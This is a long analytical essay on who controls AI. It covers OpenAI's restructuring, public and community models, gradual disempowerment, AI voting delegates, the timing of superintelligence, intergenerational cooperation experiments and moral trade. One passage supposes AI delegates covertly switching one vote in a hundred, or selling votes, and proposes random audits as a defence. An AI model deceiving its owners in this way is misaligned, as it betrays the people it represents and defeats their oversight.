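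OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have left the nonprofit running programmes in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, could challenge the plan. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), they obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. On safety and security, the company's directors must now consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. On other matters, such as lobbying, they may balance the two.

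OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its claim to govern AGI and its right to profits above the caps in exchange for a 26 percent stake. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's argument that fair compensation would have been more than half the shares. The caps mattered most if AGI made the company extremely profitable, so the public lost its claim to the excess profits in the case that OpenAI was founded to prepare for.

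Shareholders also gained the power to remove company directors with two thirds of the vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. Not For Private Gain describes this power as a threat to the nonprofit. In October 2025, the other shareholders held 74 percent, so holders of about nine tenths of those shares would have had to vote for removal if the nonprofit opposed it. If the nonprofit's stake fell to 10 percent, about three quarters would be enough. The nonprofit could still appoint replacements, but selling shares to fund its charitable work would gradually make it easier for investors to remove directors.

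**The nonprofit overseeing OpenAI has a financial stake in it.** The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had about $14 million at the start of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of its $167 billion at the end of that year was in OpenAI, so a safety decision that cut the company's value by 10 percent would cost the foundation almost $17 billion. It will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold in 15 years, which would take growth of almost 17 percent a year. Not For Private Gain worries that this gives the foundation a reason to favour speed.

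*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The two who don't are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. If both objected to something the company wanted, they would need four of the other nine to join them for a majority. The review also says that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

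The OpenAI Foundation gives a more favourable account. In announcing Christiano's appointment, it says its governance is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asks the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

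By that standard the evidence is thin. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although the safety committee can step in. CBS News reports in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". That shows the company can hold back a product, but a real test of the nonprofit would be a halt that the managers opposed.

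The courts have not settled whether OpenAI kept its founding promises. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 because he had filed it too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI maintained that advanced AI needs far more capital than a traditional nonprofit could raise. This is probably true, but it is also the problem, because OpenAI gave investors more when it needed more money, and a stock market listing would add a large group of shareholders with their own demands. As of June 2026, the company had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

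The nonprofit has therefore kept control, but in a narrower form than it had in 2019. Its board had approved a plan to give up far more, and public officials are much of the reason it didn't. A legal duty to humanity seems to need an outside enforcer with the power to block a deal. One company is not enough to establish a general rule, but DeepMind had a similar experience. Its founders spent years asking Google, its owner, for a more independent legal structure, and the talks ended in 2021 without one.

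### AI that communities and public bodies run

Communities can avoid investors if they build something cheap enough. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe the Māori language. In 2018 it asked people to read sentences aloud through an app, and about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku Media reports that the tool transcribes Māori with about 92 percent accuracy. It has refused to sell the recordings and keeps them under a licence based on guardianship, which requires that any use of the data benefit Māori.

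In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released a much larger language model, Apertus. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,000 languages. The institutions published its parameters, its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. Training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, estimated at six operations per parameter per token.

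| System | Who controls it | Scale | A much larger system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Te Hiku Media's speech tool | A Māori community broadcaster | Over 300 hours of labelled speech | OpenAI's Whisper (2022), 680,000 hours |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations | xAI's Grok 4 (2025), about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate |

Whisper used roughly 2,000 times as much speech as Te Hiku Media collected, and Grok 4 used about 80 times as much computation as Apertus. Grok 4 is no longer a leading model, so the gap between Apertus and today's best models is probably wider.

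Te Hiku Media fits Hansmann's account well. Its members share a language they want to save, and its tool was cheap enough to build without giving investors a say. But its members control only their own tool. OpenAI trained Whisper on data that included more than 1,000 hours of Māori speech, which it had gathered from the internet without asking Te Hiku Media.

Apertus shows that a small country can pay for a serious model, and the model has no shares for anyone to sell. Swiss citizens influence it mainly through the government that funds the institutions behind it, and they don't vote on how to train it, so it is publicly owned without much direct community control. Its designers can give all of it away partly because nobody expects it to decide a war or dominate an economy. A public project at the frontier would need perhaps a hundred times the money, and the officials who supplied it would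 probably want more control in return.

### Owners whom nobody needs

All these cases come from a world where organisations still need people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this need is one of the main reasons institutions serve human interests. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. Those who run institutions know that people can strike, emigrate or refuse to obey, as well as vote or complain.

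If AI does nearly all the work, that pressure weakens, even if no AI rebels and no dictator seizes power. A government that taxes AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens productive or content. A company staffed by AI has no workers who might walk out. Competition then pushes institutions to rely on people less, because those that wait for human decisions fall behind. Changes in one area also speed up changes in others, for example when companies that no longer need workers lobby for laws that suit them.

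Formal owners could keep all their shares and still lose their influence, without anyone violating their legal rights. Suppose two funds each own half of an economy. Members of the first fund review every important decision, and it grows by 10 percent a year. The second fund leaves everything to AI and grows by 20 percent a year. After 20 years, the first fund's wealth has grown nearly sevenfold, but its share of the economy has fallen from 50 percent to 15 percent. After 50 years, its share is about 1 percent.

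In OpenAI's 2023 crisis, the employees overruled the board because nobody else could do their work. According to Christiano, OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to do all of its own research within 18 months. The employees' advantage would then pass to whoever controls the computers. Without a staff that can threaten to leave, a future board might find it easier to fire a chief executive, but a chief executive might also find it easier to ignore the board if the AI systems take orders from management.

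Oil-rich countries offer some evidence for the argument. Political scientists have often found that governments funded by oil are less democratic, perhaps because they depend less on taxing their citizens, though others dispute the link. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have kept control of the proceeds. This suggests that good institutions can survive a loss of citizens' bargaining power if they are established first. But most Norwegians still work outside the oil industry and pay taxes, so their government has continued to depend on them.

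Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most don't work, yet governments treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers and soldiers who respect elections and expect to grow old themselves, while a whole population without useful work would have no such allies. Both points are plausible, and no society has yet had a whole population without useful work.

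A more direct objection is that if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, owners could tell them to protect the owners' influence, even if that slowed growth. This would work for a single owner with no rivals. With many owners, any one that accepted slower growth alone would lose ground to the others, so they would need an agreement that binds all of them. The risk of losing influence is therefore most worrying in a world with many independent owners and no common rules. Future people would be in the worst position, since they would inherit shares in institutions that had stopped depending on people's work before they were born, and could not strike to regain influence.

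### AI delegates

AI might also make ownership work better than it ever has. With 300 million owners, an evening spent studying a proposal earned each owner only about five cents. An AI delegate that could study the proposal for one cent would be worth using. It could read every document, ask its owner about anything unclear, and vote in thousands of decisions that no human would have time for. Through their delegates, owners would then monitor managers much more closely.

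Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested a simple version of AI delegates in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. They trained language models on the opinions that Brazilians gave about 67 policy proposals during the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted individual choices outside their training data with 69 to 76 percent accuracy, and newer models would probably do better. More troublingly, the predictions were significantly more accurate for liberal and college-educated participants. If delegates predict some groups' choices more accurately than others', they will tilt the result towards those groups even though everyone has an equal vote.

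A deliberate bias could be much harder to notice. Suppose a million owners are evenly divided and all use delegates from one supplier. If the delegates on one side switch one vote in a hundred, the other side wins by 505,000 to 495,000. That margin is ten times what chance would usually produce, yet an owner who checked a delegate's record would find that it had voted correctly 99 times in 100. The supplier might even be the AI company whose managers the owners were voting on.

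Delegates would also make votes easier to sell. Paying a million people a few dollars each for their votes takes a lot of organisation today, but a million delegates could negotiate a price in seconds. Both the delegates and their suppliers would need firm instructions not to sell votes.

Owners could reduce these dangers by choosing among several suppliers or by running an open-weight model on their own computers. But several brands could share a flaw, so a better safeguard would be to pick members at random, give them time and balanced information, and compare their decisions with the votes their delegates cast. This requires the attention of only a few hundred people instead of 300 million, and it would reveal a consistent bias if the auditors combined the results of many votes.

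Perfect delegates would help owners know what to ask for, but even they wouldn't give owners anything to bargain with if an institution no longer needed their consent. Delegates are therefore most useful while owners still have some leverage, because informed owners could then write rules that protect them later.

Several observations would help to settle whether many owners can keep control. One is what happens when the OpenAI Foundation, or a similar body, orders a halt that the managers and investors oppose. A halt that holds for months while rivals release their models would show that a duty to humanity can survive commercial pressure, and directors losing their seats would show that it can't. Cooperatives could also run a trial in which some members, chosen at random, receive AI delegates from different suppliers. If the delegates voted as those members do after careful study, whichever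 company supplied them, they would be an answer to apathy, because members could participate with little effort. The argument about gradual disempowerment will take longer to test. As AI takes over more work, researchers can track whether governments and companies that depend less on people also become less likely to do what most people want, and whether voters and owners who object still manage to change their decisions.

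## Do people alive now protect future generations?

People born later have no vote, even if a community owns an AI company, keeps real control of it and combines its members' wishes fairly. They also can't punish anyone who harms them, as Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*. They are safe when the choice that suits living people also suits them. Otherwise they need voters who care about them, or rules that limit what voters can choose.

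### How long would the living wait?

Almost 1 percent of people die each year, so delaying AI by a year helps people alive now only if the added safety outweighs those deaths. Suppose a new AI has an 80 percent chance of ending ordinary deaths and otherwise kills everyone. Launching it now gives each living person an 80 percent chance of survival. If the launch comes a year later, about 1 percent of them will have died first, so the delay must raise the chance of success by more than about 0.8 percentage points, to above 80.8 percent (0.8/0.99), to leave the living better off.

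Someone who counts all future lives equally would accept the delay for a much smaller gain in safety. With 8 billion people now alive and 130 billion more expected over the next thousand years, a disaster would end or prevent 138 billion lives. The delay would still let 80 million people die, and the AI had an 80 percent chance of saving them, so the average loss is 64 million lives. That is about 0.05 percent of 138 billion, so 0.05 percentage points of extra safety would be enough.

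Waiting can also endanger future people. Bostrom notes that superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague. The last column of the table includes an assumed 0.1 percent chance each year that these other dangers end humanity, until AI removes them.

| Whose lives count | Safety that a year's delay must add | The same, with other dangers |
| --- | --- | --- |
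| The 8 billion people now alive | 0.8 points | 0.88 points |
| They and the next 130 billion | 0.05 points | 0.13 points |
| They and the next trillion | 0.006 points | 0.09 points |

When other dangers are included, adding more future people hardly changes the answer. The answer then depends on whether the risk from AI is falling faster than the risks from other dangers accumulate.

At first, delaying the launch of advanced AI benefits both people alive now and future generations. Suppose the chance that launching it causes disaster starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Leaving other dangers aside, people who cared only about those alive now would wait eight years and launch at a risk of 8.6 percent. People who also counted the next 130 billion people would wait 34 years, until the risk was below 0.6 percent, and about 29 percent of those alive at the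 start would die in the meantime. Developers racing each other might not wait even eight years.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would give them about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives them longer lives on average when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone. They should therefore accept any risk below 97 percent.

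The 97 percent limit depends heavily on its assumptions. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. The limit would also fall if people cared less about the distant future. Bostrom's middle case discounts future years of life by 3 percent a year. Applying that discount to the original comparison, with a constant yearly chance of death before and after the launch, lowers the limit to about 44 percent.

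Most supporters of a pause don't want a permanent ban, so Bostrom's results on delay are more useful. In most of his cases the best delay is less than ten years. A long wait is unnecessary if safety progress is very fast, and pointless if it is very slow. He often favours moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely, because researchers learn fastest once they can study the real system. Close competition could make that pause impossible.

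People alive now also disagree about how quickly to develop advanced AI. Old and sick people gain most from fast development, since they may not survive a delay, while young and healthy people have more time to wait. Concern for relatives doesn't clearly favour either side. A grandmother may want a delay for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren may want faster development so that she lives to benefit from it.

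Bostrom doesn't present his results as the best policy all things considered. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he left the analysis of future generations' interests to later work, which might never get done. In the paper, he also warns that a pause could push development towards less careful groups or lead to an oppressive system of enforcement. Either could harm future people as well as living ones.

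### What people tell pollsters

If people followed Bostrom's model, many would want AI to arrive soon, but polls in the United States have mostly found the opposite. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

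Earlier polls that mentioned some downside of going slowly had similar results. In a May 2025 poll reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23 percent preferred speed, even if that meant mistakes. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that eight in ten voters chose a careful approach over rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China.

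Only one of these surveys included a question specifically about AI that far exceeds human abilities. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64 percent of 2,000 adults wanted nobody to build it, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, which may have biased its choice of questions, but pollsters with no such aim got similar results.

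These answers are good news for future people, but they don't show that the public is thinking about future generations. Ortutay and Sanders quote a 58-year-old truck driver whose main worry is that AI will take his job. People who fear for their jobs, dislike chatbots or expect to die in an AI disaster will say that AI is moving too fast even if they don't care about the year 2200. None of the questions included a warning that a delay might deprive people of a cure for cancer, and few people believe they could live for 1,400 years. If AI began to cure serious diseases, the same voters might demand faster development.

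Evidence is mixed on whether older people want AI developed faster than younger people do. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 56 percent of Americans aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. But wanting to lead isn't the same as wanting to go fast, and older people may just worry more about China. Axios reports that the preference for slow development was consistent across generations.

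### Games played across generations

Experiments can test whether people will give up their own money for strangers who come after them. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) gave groups of five a shared pool of 100 units, worth real money. Each person could take up to 20 units and could not gain by taking less. If the group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for another group, which stood for the next generation. If it took more, every later group got nothing.

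When people chose separately, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but that wasn't enough to sustain the pools. Only four of the 18 pools survived the first generation, and none lasted to the fourth. In most groups that emptied the pool, a minority had taken far too much.

Hauser and colleagues then had each person vote on how much everybody should take, and gave everyone the median amount. All 20 pools survived until the game ended, largely because most people were willing to hold back. If 68 percent are willing, a random group of five will include at least three of them about 81 percent of the time, and three are enough to decide the median. Voting also raised the share who held back to 88 percent, because people no longer had to fear that somebody else would take what they left. At that share, people who hold back would have a majority in almost 99 percent of groups.

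In another version, three of the five people in each group had to follow a vote among themselves, while the other two took what they liked. If both outsiders took 20, the three voters could save the pool only by taking no more than 10 between them. Hauser and colleagues used the players' real choices to simulate thousands of pools. After 15 generations, 84 percent of pools survived when the vote bound everyone, and 1.5 percent survived when it bound three people out of five. In an essay with the same title, Hauser and Rand write that the partial vote was about as bad as no vote.

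This is probably the most important result for AI. A country whose citizens voted to slow down would be like the three voters, and it could lose everything it had saved if two other countries did not slow down. A single company owned by careful people would be in an even weaker position.

The players knew exactly how much they could safely take, but nobody knows how fast AI can safely be developed. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) repeated the game with a limit of 40 units, but told some groups only that the limit was between 30 and 50. Voting worked nearly as well for those groups.

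| Experiment | What researchers measured | Without the change | With the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hauser and colleagues, binding vote | Pools that survived | 4 of 18 | 20 of 20 |
| Balmford and colleagues, binding vote, known limit | Chance that a group renewed its pool | 17% | 88% |
| Balmford and colleagues, binding vote, uncertain limit | Chance that a group renewed its pool | 23% | 85% |
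| Bayle and colleagues, one person decides instead of three | First-generation players who took a fair share or less | 70% | 98% |

Bayle and colleagues asked whether people empty the pool because they don't care about the future or because they don't trust each other. They compared groups of three, who chose separately and couldn't talk, with single players who decided for a whole generation. Nearly all the single players left enough for the next generation. From the average rates of restraint, Bayle and colleagues estimated that a pool would last 4.7 of a possible five generations if one player decided for each generation, and 1.7 if three did. The second figure is probably too low, because many players took less than their share, which made up for greedier ones.

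This is weak evidence for giving one person control of AI, because the single players were ordinary participants, and a person who had fought to control the world's most powerful technology would be much less ordinary. A binding vote solves the same problem of trust without relying on one person's character.

These games involved small sacrifices. In the version by Balmford and colleagues, nobody could earn a bonus of more than $1. Generosity also fell as the required sacrifice grew. Each time Hauser and colleagues reduced the amount that a group could safely take by 10 units, the chance that voters preserved the pool fell by about 15 percentage points. Voters who believed that a parent would die because of a delay might be far less generous than people giving up 50 cents.

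### Giving future people a speaker

In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tried appointing someone to speak for later generations. Groups of three students in Japan had ten minutes to choose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen to divide among themselves. If they took the larger sum, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next group. If every group took the larger sum, the first five would receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, while if every group took the smaller sum, each would receive 2,700 yen.

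In some groups, one student, the speaker, had to negotiate on behalf of the groups that came later. Groups with a speaker made the sustainable choice 60 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for groups without one. The speaker had no extra vote and shared in whatever money the group took, so speaking for the future brought no financial reward. The other two students also said more in favour of the sustainable option when a speaker was present. The speaker helped most in groups with few generous members.

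In this small experiment, 180 students made only 60 group decisions, 35 with a speaker and 25 without. Each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, and the students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Even with a speaker, 40 percent of groups took the larger sum. A seat for future generations on an AI company's board might therefore improve its decisions, but a seat without power would not be enough if most directors wanted to hurry.

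### Three funds for later generations

Governments with oil and mineral revenue face a choice similar to the one in these experiments, but over a longer period. Norway puts the state's oil and gas revenue into a fund that invests only abroad. Since 2001 its governments have aimed to spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which they estimated at 4 percent a year until 2017 and 3 percent since. The fund was worth around $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian.

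Norway's spending limit is a guideline that parliament can exceed, as it did during the pandemic in 2020. It has lasted because the main parties support it and everyone can see whether a government is keeping to it. The percentage also matters. If a fund earns 4 percent a year after inflation and pays out 5 percent, as Sanders's bill would allow an American AI fund to do, it loses about two fifths of its real value in 50 years.

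Alaska relied on a stronger rule. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution so that at least a quarter of mineral royalties go into a Permanent Fund. Politicians can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal, and since 1982 they have used part of the earnings to pay nearly every resident a yearly dividend. Governor Jay Hammond hoped the dividend would give residents a reason to defend the fund, and it did. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters opposed using some of the earnings to pay for government.

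But people who defend a dividend aren't necessarily protecting future generations. In 2016 another governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising much larger payments. The constitution has protected the principal from both sides. But it doesn't require the legislature to top up the fund for inflation, and in some years the legislature hasn't.

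Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, had the same aim and failed. It put part of its income from phosphate mining into a trust meant to support the islanders once the phosphate ran out. The trust held more than a billion Australian dollars around 1990. Its managers made bad investments, including a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that soon closed, and governments borrowed heavily against its property. By 2004 creditors had taken over its most valuable buildings. The people who made these decisions published little about them, so islanders could not easily see that their children's money was disappearing.

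Nauru set up a new trust in 2015 with Australia and other donors. The donors share control of it, and the government can't withdraw money until the 2030s.

| Fund | Rule that protects later generations | Who can break the rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | Spend only the expected return, and publish the accounts | Parliament, by an ordinary vote | Very large and still growing |
| Alaska | Never spend the principal | Voters, by changing the constitution | Principal intact, constant fights over earnings |
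| Nauru, first trust | Save for the time after mining | The politicians who controlled it | Nearly all gone |
| Nauru, second trust | No withdrawals until the 2030s | Nauru's government only with the donors' agreement | Intact so far |

The rules that worked kept the savings out of the ordinary budget and made any breach easy to see. Nauru's first trust failed even though it was explicitly for the future. But three countries are too few to prove that the rules made the difference. Norway has strong institutions and might have saved sensibly under many different rules.

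A similar fund for AI profits could protect future people's share of the money, but it would do nothing to stop a dangerous launch. Anyone can check a fund's balance, but there is no comparable measure of safety, so a government could reduce it for years before voters noticed.

### Guardians for people who can't complain

Wales has tried to protect future people from bad decisions of every kind through its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. The act requires public bodies to take account of the long-term effects of what they do, and a commissioner acts as guardian for later generations. The commissioner can investigate public bodies and make recommendations. Public bodies must respond publicly and explain why if they reject a recommendation, but the commissioner can't stop them from doing so.

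The best-known test was a plan for a new motorway south of Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it, and in 2019 the Welsh government dropped it, although the inspector who led the public inquiry had recommended building it. It is hard to say how much Howe's opposition mattered, because the road was also very expensive. The Act has little force in court. Also in 2019, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge the closure of a school.

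Guardians with more power haven't lasted. People alive now can abolish a guardian who becomes inconvenient, and future people can't object. In 2001, Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations who could delay a vote by asking for time to study a bill. Parliament didn't appoint another after the commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary created an independent commissioner in 2008, then made the post a deputy's job in another ombudsman's office in 2012.

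An AI guardian would therefore need a power that is useful but that the living would tolerate. One possibility is the power to delay the release of a new model once, for up to six months, while outside experts test it. On the earlier assumptions, the living would benefit from a six-month delay to an AI that would end ordinary deaths if the delay added at least 0.4 points of safety, and good tests of a dangerous system could easily do that. They would lose much less from a delay to most other models. To make the guardian hard to abolish, the company could write this power into its founding documents and require the consent of a court or another outside body for any change. The power would still bind only that company, which is also the weakness of the partial vote.

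### The horizon problem

When members of a cooperative have a right to income only while they belong and can't sell their stake when they leave, they have no financial reason to pay for anything whose benefits come after they have gone. Economists call this the horizon problem, and it is one reason why owners neglect the future.

Suppose an AI cooperative could spend $100 per member on safety research that would save each membership $12 a year for 25 years. The total saving would be $300, so the research is a good investment. But a member who expects to leave in five years would save only $60, and would vote against it. Only members who expect to stay at least nine years would gain, so if most plan to leave sooner, the cooperative will turn the research down.

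If members could sell their places, the one leaving after five years could charge a buyer for the remaining 20 years of savings, worth up to $240 before interest. Ordinary shareholders can sell in this way, so even an investor who plans to sell next year cares about a company's distant profits. But buyers pay only for what they expect to receive, so a safety measure that would save lives in 2150 without earning the company anything adds nothing to the price of a share.

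Mondragon, a large group of worker cooperatives in Spain, has a partial solution. It keeps part of each worker's share of the profits in a personal account, which the worker usually can't collect until they leave or retire, so workers who vote to reinvest profits don't lose the money. This works for investments like machinery, but spending on safety research would still reduce the accounts of workers who left before it paid off.

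Voting doesn't stop people from using up a resource they won't need later, and it can make a group more likely to do so. In *Collective choice fosters sustainable resource management in the presence of asymmetric opportunities*, groups shared a resource over six rounds and knew when the game would end. In the last round, 5 groups used up the whole resource when members chose separately, compared with 12 when they took the median vote and 15 under majority voting. This hurt nobody, because no one would need the resource afterwards. But it shows that voting helps a group do what its members want, including taking everything when they see no reason to leave any.

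A public AI fund would have a version of this problem, because citizens couldn't sell or bequeath their stake. A voter aged 75 would have good financial reasons to prefer large payments now. Many such voters would also consider their grandchildren, but the fund's rules shouldn't depend on that. If AI let people live for 1,400 years, the problem would shrink, since voters would expect to live through most of the consequences. But the riskiest decisions about AI come before anyone has such a long life to protect.

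### Asking about the sacrifice

A better survey could measure how much the living care about future people by asking how much safer AI must become to justify a one-year delay. It would tell people that if AI could end disease, waiting a year would mean that about one person in a hundred died too soon to benefit. On the earlier assumptions, people who care only about the living should ask for about 0.8 percentage points of added safety. Those who would accept 0.4 give all future people together as much weight as everyone now alive, and those who would accept 0.1 give them seven times as much.

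Many people find such small percentages hard to judge, so researchers should also ask a simpler question. They could tell a random half of participants that a failed AI would kill people alive today, and tell the other half that it would harm only people born after 2100. If support for waiting were almost as high in the second group, the public's caution would extend to future generations. If support were much lower, the 64 percent who think AI is developing too fast would mostly be protecting themselves, and future people would need binding rules to protect them.

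People may be more generous in a survey than when they have to pay, so researchers would need to check survey answers against real decisions. A public fund that owned AI shares could let randomly chosen panels of citizens decide whether to give up part of a year's dividend to pay for longer safety tests. Half of the panels would include a guardian for future generations. If most panels without a guardian gave up the money, concern for the future would be strong enough to rely on for sacrifices of that size. If only panels with a guardian did, the post would be worth creating and protecting from voters who later wanted their dividend back.

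## Does sharing power among many moral views improve the long-term future?

People who want to protect future generations disagree about what would be good for them. An environmentalist may want wild forests on an unspoiled Earth, while a utilitarian, who wants as much total welfare as possible, may want trillions of happy digital minds in other galaxies. If AI lets the people who control it shape the world for thousands of years, it matters a lot whose idea of a good future they follow.

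In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill consider two ways that sharing power among many moral views could lead to a good future. In the first, which they call convergence, most people come to agree on the right moral view and act on it. In the second, only some people do, and they get much of what they want by trading with everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is the more likely route.

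They assume that even a good society could easily miss most of what the future might offer. In a companion essay, they model the value of the future as several factors multiplied together. A society that scored 80 percent on each of ten factors, such as its treatment of animals and of digital minds, would achieve 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of the best possible value. If the factors were averaged instead, it would achieve 80 percent, and near-agreement about morality would be good enough. Much of their pessimism about convergence therefore depends on multiplying the factors.

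### Will people come to agree about what is good?

Nearly everyone wants health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people can want them for very different reasons. Advanced technology could expose the differences. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might choose a life of constant bliss, which would seem empty to someone who values achievement. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. The walkers are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

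The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy may be weak evidence that moral views improve over time, because people judge the past by modern values and would probably see progress wherever history had led. Past victories also depended on wronged people who could protest, strike and persuade others. Chickens and people not yet born can't do this, and companies could design digital workers that never complain, however badly they fare.

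AI advisers could correct factual mistakes, which cause many moral disputes. But people can ask an adviser how to get what they already want without asking whether they should want it. Greater wealth may not make people much more generous either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of the $800 billion they would earn from a 5 percent return on their roughly $16 trillion in wealth.

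Their main argument is a dilemma. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, those facts may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are no such facts, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to reach the same moral views. Even two utilitarians would converge only if they agreed on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

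The claim that people would ignore strange moral facts is less convincing, because some people have given up money and comfort for moral causes their neighbours found absurd. But convergence would require most people with power to do the same. If convergence were likely, it would hardly matter who held power, since even a dictator would probably reach the right view eventually. Doubts about whether a secure ruler would improve morally are therefore also a reason to let other people's views keep some influence.

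### Trading across moral views

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes exchanges that both sides think make the world better. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering.

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to galaxies. Suppose most people want a good life of a familiar kind, while a small group of utilitarians wants as much welfare as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians could have every other galaxy within reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they want, because the majority cares little about distant galaxies and the utilitarians give up only one of a vast number.

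A small group could gain a lot by trading, as in this invented example. Suppose a million galaxies are within reach. The majority puts 99.9 percent of its value on the Milky Way and 0.1 percent on all the others together, while the utilitarians value every galaxy equally. Each group starts with a share of every galaxy equal to its share of power. If the utilitarians have 1 percent of the power, they can trade their share of the Milky Way for the majority's share of the other galaxies. The majority then goes from 99 percent of what it wants to 99.9 percent, and the utilitarians go from 1 percent to almost 100 percent.

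| Utilitarians' share of power | What they get without trade | The most they could get by trading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | almost 100% |

The last column assumes that the majority accepts any deal that leaves it no worse off. If the majority bargained harder, the utilitarians would get less. But a group with no power gets nothing from trade, even if its wishes would take few resources to satisfy. This is the main reason to spread power among many moral views, because a view held by few people can shape the future only if some of them have something to trade.

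Living people who care about future generations could trade on their behalf, for instance by paying others to accept a slower launch of a dangerous AI. Similarly, a minority who cared about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them well.

The rarer the right moral view is, the more people must share power for at least one of them to be likely to hold it. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views held by as few as one person in a million. The table gives the chance that at least one person with power holds the right view, assuming the powerful are a random sample of humanity. Two dozen is roughly the number of people with the decisive say over the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI.

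| Who holds power | If 1 person in 1,000 has the right view | If 1 in a million has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Two dozen people | 2.4% | 0.002% |
| A million people | practically certain | 63% |
| All 8 billion people | practically certain | practically certain |

The powerful are not a random sample of people, and they might be wiser or more ruthless than average. One supporter among a million people with equal power would also have only 0.0001 percent of the power, which in the galaxy example would achieve at most 0.1 percent of what utilitarians want.

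*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that moral trade matters only if some but not all people have correct moral views and those people have significant power, a combination it calls "very specific" and perhaps unlikely. The galaxy example partly answers this objection, since a tenth of a percent of the power could be enough. But that share is enough only because the two groups want such different things.

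### Goods that everyone values a little

People may also share some moral aims while caring more about private ones. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a hypothetical case with a million people who each own a galaxy. Each could fill it with copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations.

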